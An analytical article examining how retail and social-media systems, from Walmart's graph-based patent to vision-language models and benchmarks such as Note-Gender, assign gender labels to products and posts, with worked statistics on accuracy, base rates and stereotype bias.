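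Word2Vec dates from 2013 and gives each word a single set of numbers wherever it appears, whereas current language models take the surrounding sentence into account. The experiment shows that sellers' text contains the associations and that a simple method picks them up, but it doesn't show how strongly a current model would apply them to a product. Pessach and Poblete include one example from ChatGPT. In December 2022, it suggested dolls and kitchen sets when they asked about toys for girls' skills, and cars and sports equipment when they asked about toys for boys' skills.

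### Walmart's method: labels from shoppers' visits

Besides text, shops can use data on which products people look at together. The patent application by Mane and colleagues, filed in January 2020, describes a way to fill in missing labels from this data. It mentions catalogues of about 100 million items, far too many for people to label by hand.

Software first collects each item's description and attributes, such as brand, colour, fabric, size and age group, then puts the text in lower case and removes very common words. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns the result into a vector, which is a list of numbers like a word embedding but for a whole text.

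The next step is to build a graph in which each item is a point. A line called an edge connects two items if a shopper viewed both during the same visit to the site, and the edge's weight is the number of times shoppers viewed them together. Some items already have the label male, female or unisex. Others have none, and the application also allows items with contradictory information to count as unlabelled. The jacket from the previous section, with "men's" in its title and a women's size chart, could therefore get its label from its neighbours in the graph without anyone correcting the listing.

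Training then adjusts BERT and the classifier to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation:

L = α₁ Σ_LL w·d + α₂ Σ_LU w·d + α₃ Σ_UU w·d + Σ c

The three sums with w·d run over edges between two labelled items (LL), between a labelled and an unlabelled item (LU), and between two unlabelled items (UU). In each, w is the weight of the edge and d is the distance between the two items' vectors, so the total increases when items that shoppers often view together are far apart. The developers choose α₁, α₂ and α₃ to set how much each type of edge counts. The last sum covers only labelled items, and c is large when the classifier gives an item's known label a low probability.

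Without the last sum, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every item the same vector, since all the distances would then be zero. The known labels force the men's and women's items apart, and the edges pull the unlabelled items towards whichever labelled ones they are viewed with. UU edges let this influence travel further. In the application's example, a red dress labelled female passes that label to a second dress that shoppers viewed with it. Newly labelled items can pass on their labels in turn, so a wrong label can spread too.

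### A worked example

Take a hoodie with no gender label. Shoppers viewed it 80 times together with a men's item and 20 times together with a women's item. To keep the arithmetic short, put all three on a line instead of in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Fix the men's item at 0 and the women's item at 1, let x be the position of the hoodie, set α₂ to 1 and use the squared distance. The hoodie's part of the loss is:

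80x² + 20(1 − x)²

The slope of this curve is 160x − 40(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.2. The loss there is 16, compared with 20 at the men's item and 25 halfway between the men's and women's items. This places the hoodie much closer to the men's item, so a classifier that splits the line in the middle will label it male. With squared distance, x always equals the women's item's share of the views, here 20 out of 100.

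The application does not specify which distance to use, and the choice affects where the hoodie is placed. With the plain distance, the loss is 80x + 20(1 − x), or 20 + 60x, which is lowest at x = 0. The hoodie would then be placed exactly where the men's item is, and the 20 views with the women's item would have no effect on its position.

A real hoodie cannot move this freely, because BERT computes its position from its description. Training can move the hoodie only by changing BERT, which also moves other items with similar descriptions. One hoodie with many views could therefore pull similar hoodies towards "male", including some that shoppers rarely looked at.

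### What the method assumes about shoppers

Mane and colleagues assume that people tend to view items for one gender during a visit. This is plausible for many visits, but the application contains no data to support it. A parent may buy for a son and a daughter in one visit, couples may share an account, and a woman who likes men's hoodies may compare five of them. In the Highsnobiety survey, most respondents had bought from the other gender's department at some point.

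The method also uses raw counts, which depend on how busy each part of the shop is. Suppose that 80% of clothing views on the site are of men's items. A hoodie that interests everyone equally would still be viewed alongside men's items about 80 times for every 20 times alongside women's. In the example above, that hoodie would be labeled male because men's items get more views overall. Dividing each count by the number expected from the two items' popularity would correct for this.

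The loss combines known labels, which mostly come from sellers and record whom a product is meant for, with edges, which record what people looked at. If many women start viewing a men's hoodie, the edges pull its label towards "female" even though its maker still intends it for men. A shop could reasonably want either kind of label, but this method blends them into one value.

For items with little text, the application turns to photos. It sets the limit at fewer than five attributes, although one passage gives fewer than four. A ResNet, a type of neural network for images, converts the photo into a vector. During training, the system learns to place each photo closer to its own item's text than to other texts:

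d(photo, its own text) + m < d(photo, another text)

The margin m is a minimum gap that the developers choose. Once the photo's vector is close to those of similar products, a classifier can label the item even if it has almost no description. The labels of plain items with short listings therefore depend most on appearance.

The application describes gender labels as a way to avoid recommending items for the wrong gender, which shows that Walmart considered missing labels a problem worth solving. It gives no accuracy figures and does not show whether Walmart used the system.

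### Vision-language models in retail

Since then, shops have moved towards larger models that handle text and images together and fill in many attributes at once. Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, began with basic categorisation in 2018 and later adopted vision-language models. By 2025, it was making 40 million calls a day to these models. It fine-tunes small, openly available models on its own catalogue, most recently a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. When merchants add a product, the system suggests a category and any missing attributes. It also merges information from different shops that sell the same item into one record.

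Shopify's examples of attributes are colour, size, material, brand and model. Gender is not among them, so the post does not show whether the system suggests gender labels or how accurate they would be.

Shopify's method for making reference labels could affect gender labels. Several language models each generate a label for a product. For test items, people choose among these labels. For training items, another model selects the best label or none, and people are involved only as a fallback. If all the models labeled hoodies as men's by default, the training labels would contain that bias, and few people would see them. People reviewing the test items might catch it, unless they also assumed that hoodies are for men.

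In July 2026, Martinez, Negri and colleagues presented a related approach from Amazon in *Scalable Visual Attribute Recognition in E-Commerce Products via Automated Synthetic Label Generation*. They worked only with attributes that a photo can show. They started with CLIP, a type of model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. They inserted each possible value of an attribute into a fixed sentence, which for children's sunglasses would give "A picture of a kid age range sunglasses". The value whose sentence best matched the picture became the label.

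Six CLIP models did this separately, with accuracies between 63.5% and 70.2% on about 9,700 items that people had labelled. Averaging the six raised accuracy to 72.4%. Keeping only the items on which most of the models agreed raised it to 78.4% but excluded 18.4% of the items. Martinez and colleagues then trained a faster classifier on the remaining labels.

This classifier gives no label when its confidence is below a cut-off. For each value of each attribute, the researchers chose the lowest cut-off at which at least 90% of the remaining predictions were correct. The researchers switched off values that never reached this target. In a trial on millions of products, an average of 60.8% of predictions were above the cut-off. In a check by human annotators, only 56.4% of the values stayed on, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. Those switched off were mostly ambiguous, such as "platform" among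 types of heel, or differed from each other only in small details, such as "knee-length" and "midi".

The experiment by Martinez and colleagues covered more than 100 attributes. Those they name include colour, neck style, sleeve length and age range, but not gender. The experiment was offline, and they leave use in a working shop to future research.

Applying the cut-offs to gender would help by letting the system leave a plain hoodie unlabelled. But "unisex" is an ambiguous value and might miss the 90% target. If the developers switched it off and left "male" and "female" on, the system could still label a product male or female, or leave it unlabelled, but it could never label a product unisex.

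*Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that some attributes do not apply to every item. For example, the fabric of an outer garment is undefined in a picture with no jacket or coat. A single macro F1 score does not show whether a model missed that an attribute does not apply or chose the wrong value for one that does. Gender labels have the same problem with shoelaces and umbrellas, and a list of male, female and unisex has no value for "does not apply".

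The other problem is distinguishing what the picture shows from what the model assumes. Trabelsi, Zontak and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters when Building Vision Language Models for Product Image Analysis?*, built a benchmark for this. A vision-language model that reports a pink backpack is describing the image, but if it adds that the backpack is for girls, it is relying on what it learned elsewhere, unless something in the picture, such as a printed label, indicates this.

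Some small public models openly include gender as a label. *AutoCatalogAI CLIP Multi-Task Classifier*, by mohsin416, is a CLIP-based model for fashion photos, and gender is the first attribute listed among its predictions. The page for another fashion model, *fashion attribute lab*, includes a warning that its gender label is the product's target category in the dataset, "not the gender of a person". Anyone can download such a model and use it to fill in a catalogue's gender column.

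## How a prompted model labels social media posts

Social media users do not normally state whom a post is for, so a model that labels posts by gender has to infer this from the words and pictures. Most of the direct evidence on how prompted models do this comes from one task, Note-Gender. It uses posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform known in English as RedNote, where posts are called notes.

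### What the model is given

Note-Gender has a text version and a version with pictures. The text version is part of *SNS-Bench* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. The benchmark has 6,658 questions in eight tasks, such as classifying a post or judging whether it matches a search. The version with pictures is part of *SNS-Bench-VL*, which was released in May 2025 and has 4,001 questions.

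In the picture version, the model receives a post's title, text and image and must decide which gender the post is "more suitable for". It must answer with a single number: 1 for male, 2 for female or 3 for neutral. There is no option for "can't tell", so neutral must cover posts that suit everyone, posts with no evidence and posts with conflicting cues.

The published example is a post titled "Emoji Pack", whose author asks whether any "sisters" want to share emoji packs. The reference label is "female", presumably because of the word "sisters". That label is reasonable because the author addresses women, but "neutral" would be reasonable too, because emoji packs suit anyone.

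The developers used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to help filter the questions, and reviewers checked them. Under the filtering prompt, the model rates from 1 to 5 how well the image, question and answer fit together, and how much the answer depends on seeing the image. On the first scale, a 5 means the answer follows from the content without much guessing, while a 3 can mean there is "significant room for inference".

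A filter like this favours posts with obvious cues. A post that addresses "sisters" will probably pass, but a post about a weekend trip may not if its author wrote it for male friends without mentioning them. The filter could also remove posts that go against a stereotype. If an annotator labelled a car repair post female because its author wrote it for women drivers, a model that associates cars with men might rate the label as a poor fit. This is a risk of the method and is not known to have affected the data.

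### Suitability and appeal

The developers describe the task in terms of appeal rather than suitability, with neutral posts being those likely to attract both genders. *RedOne 2.0* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about one of Xiaohongshu's models, likewise describes the text version as a test of "gender-sensitive appeal".

These descriptions can lead to different labels. A post on how to check a used car for faults would suit anyone buying one, but it may attract mostly men. An annotator who thinks about suitability should label it neutral, and one who thinks about appeal may label it male. Both would be following a description of the task, but the model's label is scored as wrong if it differs from the annotator's.

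Appeal is also easy to confuse with readership, which depends on who uses the platform. About 70% of Xiaohongshu's users are young women, according to marketing company data cited in The China Story's *Who's Afraid of the Little Red Book*. This second-hand figure may have changed, but it implies that men make up at most about 30% of users.

Suppose 70 women and 30 men see a post, and half of each group like it. Of the 50 people who like it, 35 are women, even though it appeals equally to both groups. Men would have to be 2.3 times as likely as women to like the post for equal numbers of each to like it. An annotator who labels posts by who usually reads about the topic on Xiaohongshu could therefore label many posts female that men like just as much.

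### What 77 questions can show

Only 77 of the questions in SNS-Bench-VL are about gender. These are the results for five of the 29 models:

| Model | Correct out of 77 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 61.0% | 50% to 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 77.9% | 67% to 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 90.9% | 82% to 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71 | 92.2% | 84% to 96% |
| QVQ-72B | 74 | 96.1% | 89% to 99% |

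The interval gives a plausible range for the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited supply of similar posts. A rough version of the margin on each side is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For GPT-4o, p is 0.61 and n is 77, so the margin is about 11 percentage points. The table uses the Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for scores near 100%.

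GPT-4o got between 23 and 27 fewer questions right than the top three models. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, even after allowing for the number of comparisons. With 29 models there are 406 possible pairs, and about 20 of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck if all the models were equally good.

GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4o is less certain. If the two models were equally good, a gap of 13 questions would arise by chance about one time in 40. With 406 pairs of models to choose from, that is weak evidence of a real difference.

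The order of the top three models means very little. Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat Gemini by one question, and QVQ beat Gemini by four. Even if QVQ answered everything that Gemini got right plus four more, two equally good models would split four questions that unevenly one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

Some of the published scores are also odd. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.0% on the gender task, but a compressed version of the same model scored 88.3%, although compression normally lowers accuracy slightly. The compressed 7B and 72B models have identical scores on six of the benchmark's 12 measures, including gender, so the table may contain a mix-up. QVQ scored 93.0% on a task of rating relevance on five levels, where no other model got above 60.6%, but only 24.2% on reading text in pictures, where most models were above 70%. I would not rely much on its 96.1% for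 gender.

The filtering is another reason for caution, because it was done partly with a Qwen model, and QVQ belongs to the same family. If that model filtered out questions whose answers it rated implausible, other Qwen models had an advantage. This cannot fully explain the high scores, because Gemini did about as well without belonging to the Qwen family, and two smaller Qwen models, with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored only 59.7% and 76.6%. Repeating the filtering with another company's model would show how much the choice of model affects the scores.

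### Posts labelled female

The developers published confusion matrices for four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, InternVL3-38B and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They describe all four as reliable on posts labelled male or neutral. Posts labelled female were the hardest. Gemini identified 96% of them, while Qwen and InternVL often answered neutral. GPT-4o missed nearly half, apparently also by answering neutral. (The developers' commentary has "highly relevant" at this point, a phrase that seems to come from a different task.)

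These descriptions suggest that most of the posts were probably labelled female. GPT-4o made 30 errors on the 77 posts. If 55 were labelled female and it missed 26 of them, it made only four errors on the other 22. If just 30 were labelled female and it missed 14, it made 16 errors on the other 47, too many to call it reliable on those posts. With 55 posts labelled female, a program that answered "female" every time would score 71% and beat GPT-4o. The test would also have at most 22 male posts, too few to give a dependable measure of a model's accuracy on them.

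When GPT-4o erred, it mostly failed to assign a gender where the annotators had assigned one, which is the opposite of the usual worry about stereotypes. For example, "neutral" counts as an error on the emoji post.

GPT-4o's errors on the gender questions probably don't come from a general lack of ability. Phi-3.5-vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, averaged only 48.0% on the whole benchmark, against 72.3% for GPT-4o, but it got eight more of the gender questions right than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o may need stronger evidence to answer "female", or it may interpret "suitable for" more literally than the annotators did.

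### Xiaohongshu's own models

Scores on the text version are mostly higher. The scores Zhao and colleagues report all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 193, so the test probably has 193 questions. The best model, GLM-4.5, got 92.8%, or 179 correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B each had one fewer correct answer. GPT-4o got 88.1%, compared with 61.0% with pictures. The two versions have different numbers of questions and may differ in difficulty, so this gap does not show that pictures confuse the model.

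Xiaohongshu has also trained models on its own data. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in three stages. They used general text and social media text grouped with data on how users had interacted with it, then examples of specific tasks, such as predicting hashtags, and finally pairs of better and worse answers.

The successor, RedOne 2.0, starts from Qwen3 models and changes the order of training. It begins with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well. Next comes fine-tuning on the weakest tasks, followed by more reinforcement learning. The aim was partly to avoid a "seesaw" in which a model improves at the tasks it trains on and gets worse at others. Zhao and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

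The table compares each model with the one it started from:

| Model | Average on SNS-Bench, before and after | Gender task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RedOne 7B | 52.9% → 66.9% | 88.1% → 70.5% |
| RedOne 32B | 58.9% → 69.0% | 90.7% → 81.9% |
| RedOne 2.0 4B | 51.8% → 67.6% | 79.3% → 78.8% |
| RedOne 2.0 30B | 57.0% → 69.0% | 90.2% → 81.9% |

Average scores rose by 10 to 16 points, but no model improved on gender. RedOne 7B got worse on only one of the eight tasks, gender, where it answered 34 fewer questions correctly, too many to put down to chance. RedOne 32B and RedOne 2.0 30B answered 17 and 16 fewer correctly, and those declines are probably real too. RedOne 2.0 4B answered one fewer correctly, which is not a meaningful change.

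Strangely, training on a platform's own posts made the model worse at reproducing labels for that platform's posts. One possible reason is forgetting. The overview of RedOne's training lists 12 tasks, none of which is labelling by gender, so training on them may have weakened whatever the model used for that labelling.

The models may instead have learned something true about Xiaohongshu's users that conflicts with the annotators' labels. The training data included records of what people did on the platform, which might show, for instance, that men read many posts about skincare. A model could then score lower even though it had a better idea of the audience. Confusion matrices from before and after training would help to distinguish this explanation from forgetting, since forgetting should scatter the errors, while knowledge of the audience should make particular errors more common.

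This evidence does not show that Xiaohongshu labels live posts by gender. The live uses the two papers report are detecting harmful posts, suggesting searches and rewriting titles. The models compared here all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Agreement with annotators and correctness

High agreement with the reference labels is useful to a company that wants a cheaper replacement for its annotators. It also shows that a model can detect conventions such as addressing female readers as "sisters" without labelled examples in the prompt. But the model's labels can also match the annotators' because both reflect the same stereotypes.

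Suppose annotators labelled 20 skincare posts female. Careful records of who liked each post show that 14 appeal mainly to women and six appeal equally to both genders. One model answers "female" for all 20. It agrees with the annotators every time but is right about the audience for only 14 posts, or 70%. Another model answers "neutral" for the six. It is right about all 20 and agrees with the annotators on only 70%. The benchmark would rank the worse model first. (These numbers are invented.)

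Training can reinforce the problem. For questions with a fixed answer, the reward in RedOne 2.0's reinforcement learning is:

R(O, A) = 1 if O = A, and 0 otherwise

O is the model's output and A is the reference answer. If a developer used this rule to train a model on gender labels, the model would receive the full reward for repeating an annotator's stereotype and no reward for correcting it.

The choice of posts also affects how much agreement is possible. The best models match the Note-Gender labels more than 90% of the time, whereas the people who rated writing style for Chen and colleagues mostly disagreed with one another. This is partly because Note-Gender has three options instead of five, and a post's topic is usually a better clue to its audience than its style is. But the filtering probably also removed many posts that people would disagree on. An ordinary feed still contains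 them, so a model would probably agree with annotators less often there.

Having several men and women label each post separately would show which labels are contested. Comparing the labels with what readers do would be a better test of appeal, but raw counts of likes are misleading because the platform's software determines who sees a post, and some users word their posts to influence this. If 2,000 women and 200 men see a post, and 100 of the women and 10 of the men like it, 91% of the likes come from women. But 5% of each group liked the post, so it is neutral by that measure.

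## Which words and products models treat as male or female

The Note-Gender scores measure how often a model's labels match the annotators', but they don't show which words or products led it to choose a label. Studies of shopping histories and of how-to guides come closer to showing this.

### Shopping histories

*The LLM Wears Prada*, by Luca and colleagues, gave five language models the Amazon purchase histories of 1,781 women and 1,668 men and asked whether each shopper was male or female. The models' F1 scores were between about 0.66 and 0.70, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. The models labeled shoppers rather than products, but the researchers then checked which products were more common among the shoppers that a model had called female.

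They measured this with the log odds ratio. The odds of a product are the number of purchases of it divided by the number of all other purchases. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 purchases by shoppers the model called female were nail polish, compared with 5 of every 1,000 by shoppers it called male (invented numbers). The odds are 30/970, or 0.0309, for the first group and 5/995, or 0.0050, for the second. Then:

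log odds ratio = ln(0.0309 / 0.0050) ≈ 1.82

A product that is equally common in both groups scores 0. Positive values lean female and negative values lean male, and with natural logarithms a value of 2 means that the odds are about seven times as high in one group as in the other. The table gives the three strongest associations on each side for four of the models, and for the shoppers' real genders:

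| Labels from | Strongest towards male | Strongest towards female |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Headphones (−2.07), downloadable software (−1.93), electronic devices (−1.84) | Eyelash curlers (2.13), makeup primer (1.88), other fashion items (1.71) |
| QwQ 32B | Battery chargers or testers (−2.31), controllers (−1.89), motherboards (−1.85) | Nail polish (2.28), hair extensions (2.06), bras (1.83) |
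| GPT-4o | Input/output cards (−2.26), gaming equipment (−2.14), power tools (−2.02) | Bras (2.01), nail polish (1.96), dresses (1.93) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Automotive parts (−2.22), electronic devices (−1.95), headphones (−1.73) | Make-up (2.03), glitter (1.83), dresses (1.83) |
| Real genders | End mills (−2.31), tuners (−1.89), amplifiers (−1.85) | Vehicle lift kits (2.28), DVD players (1.83), birdbaths (1.83) |

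The models largely agree with one another. Electronics, computer parts and tools lean male, and cosmetics and clothes lean female.

These numbers are based on whole shopping histories, so a product can become associated with a gender because of the other products people bought. Shower caps score 1.83 for QwQ, perhaps only because people who bought them also bought nail polish. QwQ might not label a shower cap female if it were the only product in the history.

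The models also explained their answers. Gemma 3 27B, the fifth model, labelled one man female, citing hair extensions, tooth whitener, moisturiser and skin cleanser. It treated books as neutral in that explanation but as evidence of a female buyer in another. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. One of GPT-4o's published explanations gives reasons for thinking the buyer is female, although the answer listed is "male", but that may be a mistake in the table.

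### Where the models contradict the purchase records

Some of the models' associations contradict the purchase data. Vehicle lift kits (which raise a car's suspension), DVD players and accessories for powersport vehicles all lean strongly towards women in the real purchases, but all five models linked them with men. For DVD players, the value is 1.83 in the purchase data and between −0.47 and −1.08 in the models' answers. Medical supplies lean towards men in the data (−1.21) but slightly towards women in the models' answers (0.17 to 0.46).

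Luca and colleagues also compared lists of products using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. The overlap between a model's list and the real one was 0.57 to 0.62 for male products and 0.46 to 0.50 for female ones. If the lists are equally long, they share roughly three quarters of the male products and two thirds of the female ones. The models were therefore less accurate about what women buy than about what men buy.

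The reversals may be unreliable, however. In the table above, the rows for real genders and QwQ have the same three male values and the same top female value, but for completely different products. More values match further down the two lists. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and one list may contain numbers copied from the other. The direction of the pattern for real genders could still be right, but its size is doubtful.

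The counts may also be small. A product category needed only 33 purchases to be included, and one shopper could make many of them. For example, a woman who runs a garage could easily buy half of those lift kits. With so many categories, some reversals would also appear by chance.

Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) collected the histories from 5,027 volunteers and described them in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*. Luca and colleagues kept only people who did not share their account. These people may still have bought products for others, since only 24% of the volunteers in the full dataset lived alone. A woman who orders a lift kit for her husband's truck, for example, counts as a female buyer. The volunteers were also younger than the general population and more likely to have a degree. The "real pattern" is therefore a record of who placed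 the orders in one sample.

### Asking for an unbiased answer

In a second round, Luca and colleagues told the models to avoid biases and stereotypes. F1 fell by only about 0.008, and the models declined to answer in 2% to 7% of cases.

The associations persisted, though many of the products changed. Make-up mostly dropped from the top of the female lists. The products GPT-4o most strongly associated with women were now baby jumpers and walkers, blood lancets and wallpaper, and those it most strongly associated with men were fitness benches, calisthenics stands and travel garment bags. Despite the instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled one shopper female partly because of candles, pillows, rugs and cleaning products.

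The instruction conflicts with the task, which helps explain this result. The purchases are the only information the model has, so it can do better than chance only by linking products with genders. A model that followed the instruction completely would have to refuse or guess at random. The fact that some associations remain does not prove bias, since a perfectly accurate model would also link bras with women. Evidence of stereotyping comes from cases where the model's associations are stronger than the real ones or point the other way.

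A model can validly answer "unisex" when labelling a product, without refusing, so the same instruction might work better for products. Luca and colleagues did not test this, and their models are now more than a year old.

### Topics and occupations

Other studies find similar associations when the input is a question or a request for recommendations. *DAIQ* (2025) gave models questions that contained no information about who was asking, and examined whether they inferred the person's gender anyway. The models associated women with roles such as nurse, teacher, caregiver and solo traveller, and men with roles such as investor and cybersecurity professional. Several fields appear in both groups but at different ranks. For example, the models associated "hospitality staff" with women and "travel or hospitality manager" with men. A model with these associations might label a post about hotel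 work female and a post about running a hotel male.

Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, looked at which products models recommend to people of different genders and races. They conclude that models can perpetuate stereotypes even in this apparently neutral context.

### Guides "for girls" and "for guys"

The how-to site wikiHow allows a more direct test, because some of its writers state their intended audience in the title, as in "Look Rich Without Being Rich (for Guys)". Researchers can use these notes as reference labels. For *How-to Guides for Specific Audiences*, Fanton, Falenska and Roth collected 993 guides for women or girls and 209 for men or boys.

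Some guides have separate versions for girls and boys. In "Act Like a Kid Again", the girls' version recommends fruit and vegetables and warns against too much sugar, while the boys' version recommends their favourite childhood snacks, including candy bars and cotton candy. Other guides for women and men hardly overlap in topic. There are 118 guides for women whose titles start with "Be", such as "Be Cute at School", and 20 for men, such as "Be Cool in High School".

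The best of their simple classifiers used the guides' words, style and length, and reached a macro F1 of 0.71. A program that always answered "women" would have scored 0.47. Strong cues for women included "cute" and "makeup". For men they included "hers", because the writers assumed that men's partners are women. (The test contained only 14 guides for men, so a couple of different answers would have changed the score noticeably.)

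Fanton and Roth (2024), in *On Shortcuts and Biases*, repeated the task with fine-tuned language models and reached 0.86. They identified the cues using integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's prediction among the words of the text. It starts from a blank text and moves towards the real one in small steps. At each step it calculates how much a slight change in each word's numbers would change the model's output:

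score of a word = (its numbers − the blank's numbers) × average slope along the way

Each word is represented by a long list of numbers, so the software does this for each number and adds up the results to get the word's score. The scores of all the words add up to the total change in the output. If the probability of "women" is 0.50 for the blank text and 0.90 for the real one, the scores might be 0.25 for "pink", 0.20 for "dress" and −0.05 for "work", which add up to 0.40.

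Most of the highest-scoring words named the audience or were pronouns. The top ten included "girl", "women" and "she" for women, and "guy", "boys" and "his" for men. The only product was "makeup". Words like "pretty" and "pink" for women, and "handsome" and "nerd" for men, ranked lower. This is fairly reassuring for texts that address their readers directly, but not for texts without audience words or pronouns, like the listing for the grey sweatshirt.

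Fanton and Roth also tested 243 Italian guides, and the best model scored 0.83. In Italian, an adjective's ending can show whether the writer is addressing a woman or a man. "Sure" is *sicura* for a woman and *sicuro* for a man. Eight of the top ten words for women were grammatically feminine, and all ten for men were masculine. A model could learn to label Italian posts well from these endings and then do much worse on English ones.

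The same cue can point to women in one dataset and men in another, as hair does. In the shopping study, hair ties, hair clips and hair extensions were all cues for women. On wikiHow, 8% of the men's guides but only 1% of the women's were about hairstyles, and "hair" was a cue for men in a later study of the same guides. One possible reason is that the labels record where writers felt a need to name the audience. People writing about hair may add "for guys" when they expect readers to assume a female audience, much as Amazon's sellers may add "for women" to cameras.

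### People and models on short passages

The later study, *A Diachronic Analysis of Human and Model Predictions on Audience Gender* (Fanton, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), compared early and revised versions of the 1,202 guides. Fine-tuned models scored between 0.84 and 0.90 on both, but the influential words changed. A model called RoBERTa relied on words like "friends" and "parents" to identify guides for women when trained on the early versions, and on "makeup", "pretty", "pink" and "skirt" when trained on the revised ones. For men, "gentleman" and "nerd" replaced "hair" and "jeans".

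Fanton and colleagues conclude that the reliance on stereotypical words has grown, but their evidence is weak. They judged by eye which words were stereotypical, and another model, BERT, already relied on "skirt", "mascara" and "lipstick" in the early versions. If the growth is real, it comes from volunteers editing the guides, not from newer models being more biased.

They then took 200 short passages from the guides, half for women and half for men, and had 84 people in the United States rate the intended audience on a five-point scale. They labelled each passage "women" or "men" by the average of its 21 ratings, dropping four whose average was exactly in the middle. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the paper's figures rather than reported in it. They assume the remaining 196 passages were still evenly split.

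| Labeller | Macro F1 | Answered "women" | Women's passages recognised | Men's passages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on early versions | 0.70 | 72% | 94% | 50% |
| BERT trained on revised versions | 0.70 | 58% | 79% | 62% |
| People | 0.82 | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The two models have the same F1 but make different errors. The first correctly labels nearly all the women's passages but only about half of the men's.

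Both models did worse on the passages than on whole guides, which are longer and so more likely to contain a word like "girls" or "guys". On the passages that played no part in choosing the models, they scored only 0.67. The people's score of 0.82 comes from averaging 21 ratings, which cancels out many individual mistakes, so a typical person would probably have scored lower.

Both the models and the raters answered "women" too often. The training data are a likely cause for the models, because about 83% of all the guides were for women. "Women" was therefore usually the right answer during training, but the test had equal numbers for women and men. It is unclear why the raters, who had no such training, leaned the same way. They chose "women" for about 18 passages too many, and many of the passages are paired versions of the same text, so the excess may partly be chance.

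One passage for boys, from "Embarrass Your Arch Enemy", told readers not to cry and run away, and both people and models wrongly assigned it to women. Fanton and colleagues suspect that the word "cry" misled the raters.

Two passages came from a guide called "Deal With Wanting to Be a Woman (for Men)". People and models again answered "women", and Fanton and colleagues count this as an error caused by stereotypes. But one passage addresses readers who feel horrible when others call them "he" or group them with the boys. Some of these readers are presumably trans women, for whom "women" is the better answer and the reference label is wrong.

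### The base-rate defence

A defender of these models can say that they have only learned the facts. Women buy most nail polish, so a model that links nail polish with women is right more often than one that does not.

If accuracy is the only goal and the only choices are male and female, a model does better on average by using the base rate, meaning how often each label is right for a topic. Suppose that of 100 baking posts with no other clues, 60 interest mainly women and 40 mainly men. A model that labels them all female is right 60 times. A model that labels 60 at random as female and the rest as male is right only about 52 times (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

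When 60% of cases have the same gender label and nothing else distinguishes the cases, a model that must choose one label for each is most accurate if it always chooses the majority label. It then gives that label to 100% of cases, even if it estimated the 60% rate perfectly. This is a form of bias amplification caused by reducing a probability to a single word.

The defence based on the number of errors also leaves out whom they affect. All 40 posts that interest mainly men get the wrong label, and none of the others do. Random errors would be spread across all the posts, but here a man who bakes finds that nearly everything he likes is labelled "female".

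Whether a label is worth giving also depends on what an error costs. If a correct label does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 4 units of harm, labelling at probability p pays off only when:

p − 4(1 − p) > 0

This means p must exceed 80%. A 60% base rate would therefore be too low to justify labeling a post, though it would be enough to justify a guess in a quiz.

Critics of stereotypes can also misuse base rates. Luca and colleagues object to Gemma's use of tooth whitener and skin cleanser as signs of a female buyer because 17.2% of the men had bought such products. Judging whether they are signs of a female buyer also requires knowing how many women had bought them. If 40% of the women had (an invented number), and there were equally many men and women, about 70% of the buyers would be women. The products would then be evidence that a buyer is female, though about 30% of buyers would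 still be men.

A model can also combine accurate base rates badly. Suppose women are three times as likely as men to buy nail polish, nail files and nail dryers. If one person buys all three and a model treats each purchase as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds and gets 27 to 1 that the buyer is a woman, or 96%. But someone who paints their nails tends to buy all three, so the second and third purchases add very little evidence. The right answer might be nearer 3 to 1, or 75%. Luca and colleagues did not test for this error, but models that count up "female" items in their explanations could easily make it.

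Some stereotypes have no base rate behind them. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* summarises a study in which researchers had ChatGPT write 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average, though US census data show no such systematic age difference. The association probably came from online media, which also showed women as younger. The study concerns people's ages rather than gender labels, but it shows that a strong association in a model's output does not prove a real difference. Anyone who defends a product's gender label by citing base rates needs figures for that product.

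### The annotators' own stereotypes

A model can also learn the stereotypes of the annotators who supply its reference labels. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine participants at a French university predicted people's gender from social information such as occupation. Five relied on stereotypes and four preferred neutral answers. The models tested made similar but slightly weaker associations between occupations and men.

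Nine people are too few to show how common each approach is, but the split illustrates how a majority vote can hide disagreement. If five of nine annotators label every plumbing post male and the other four label them all neutral, the final label is "male" every time. Anyone who sees only the final labels would think the annotators all agreed.

Agreement between annotators also varies by country. For *GENDIS* (2026), annotators classified how people talked about gender in 3,200 YouTube comments from each of three countries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for India, 0.72 for Kenya and 0.49 for Nigeria. A model trained on all three sets would learn from much less consistent labels for Nigeria than for the other two countries.

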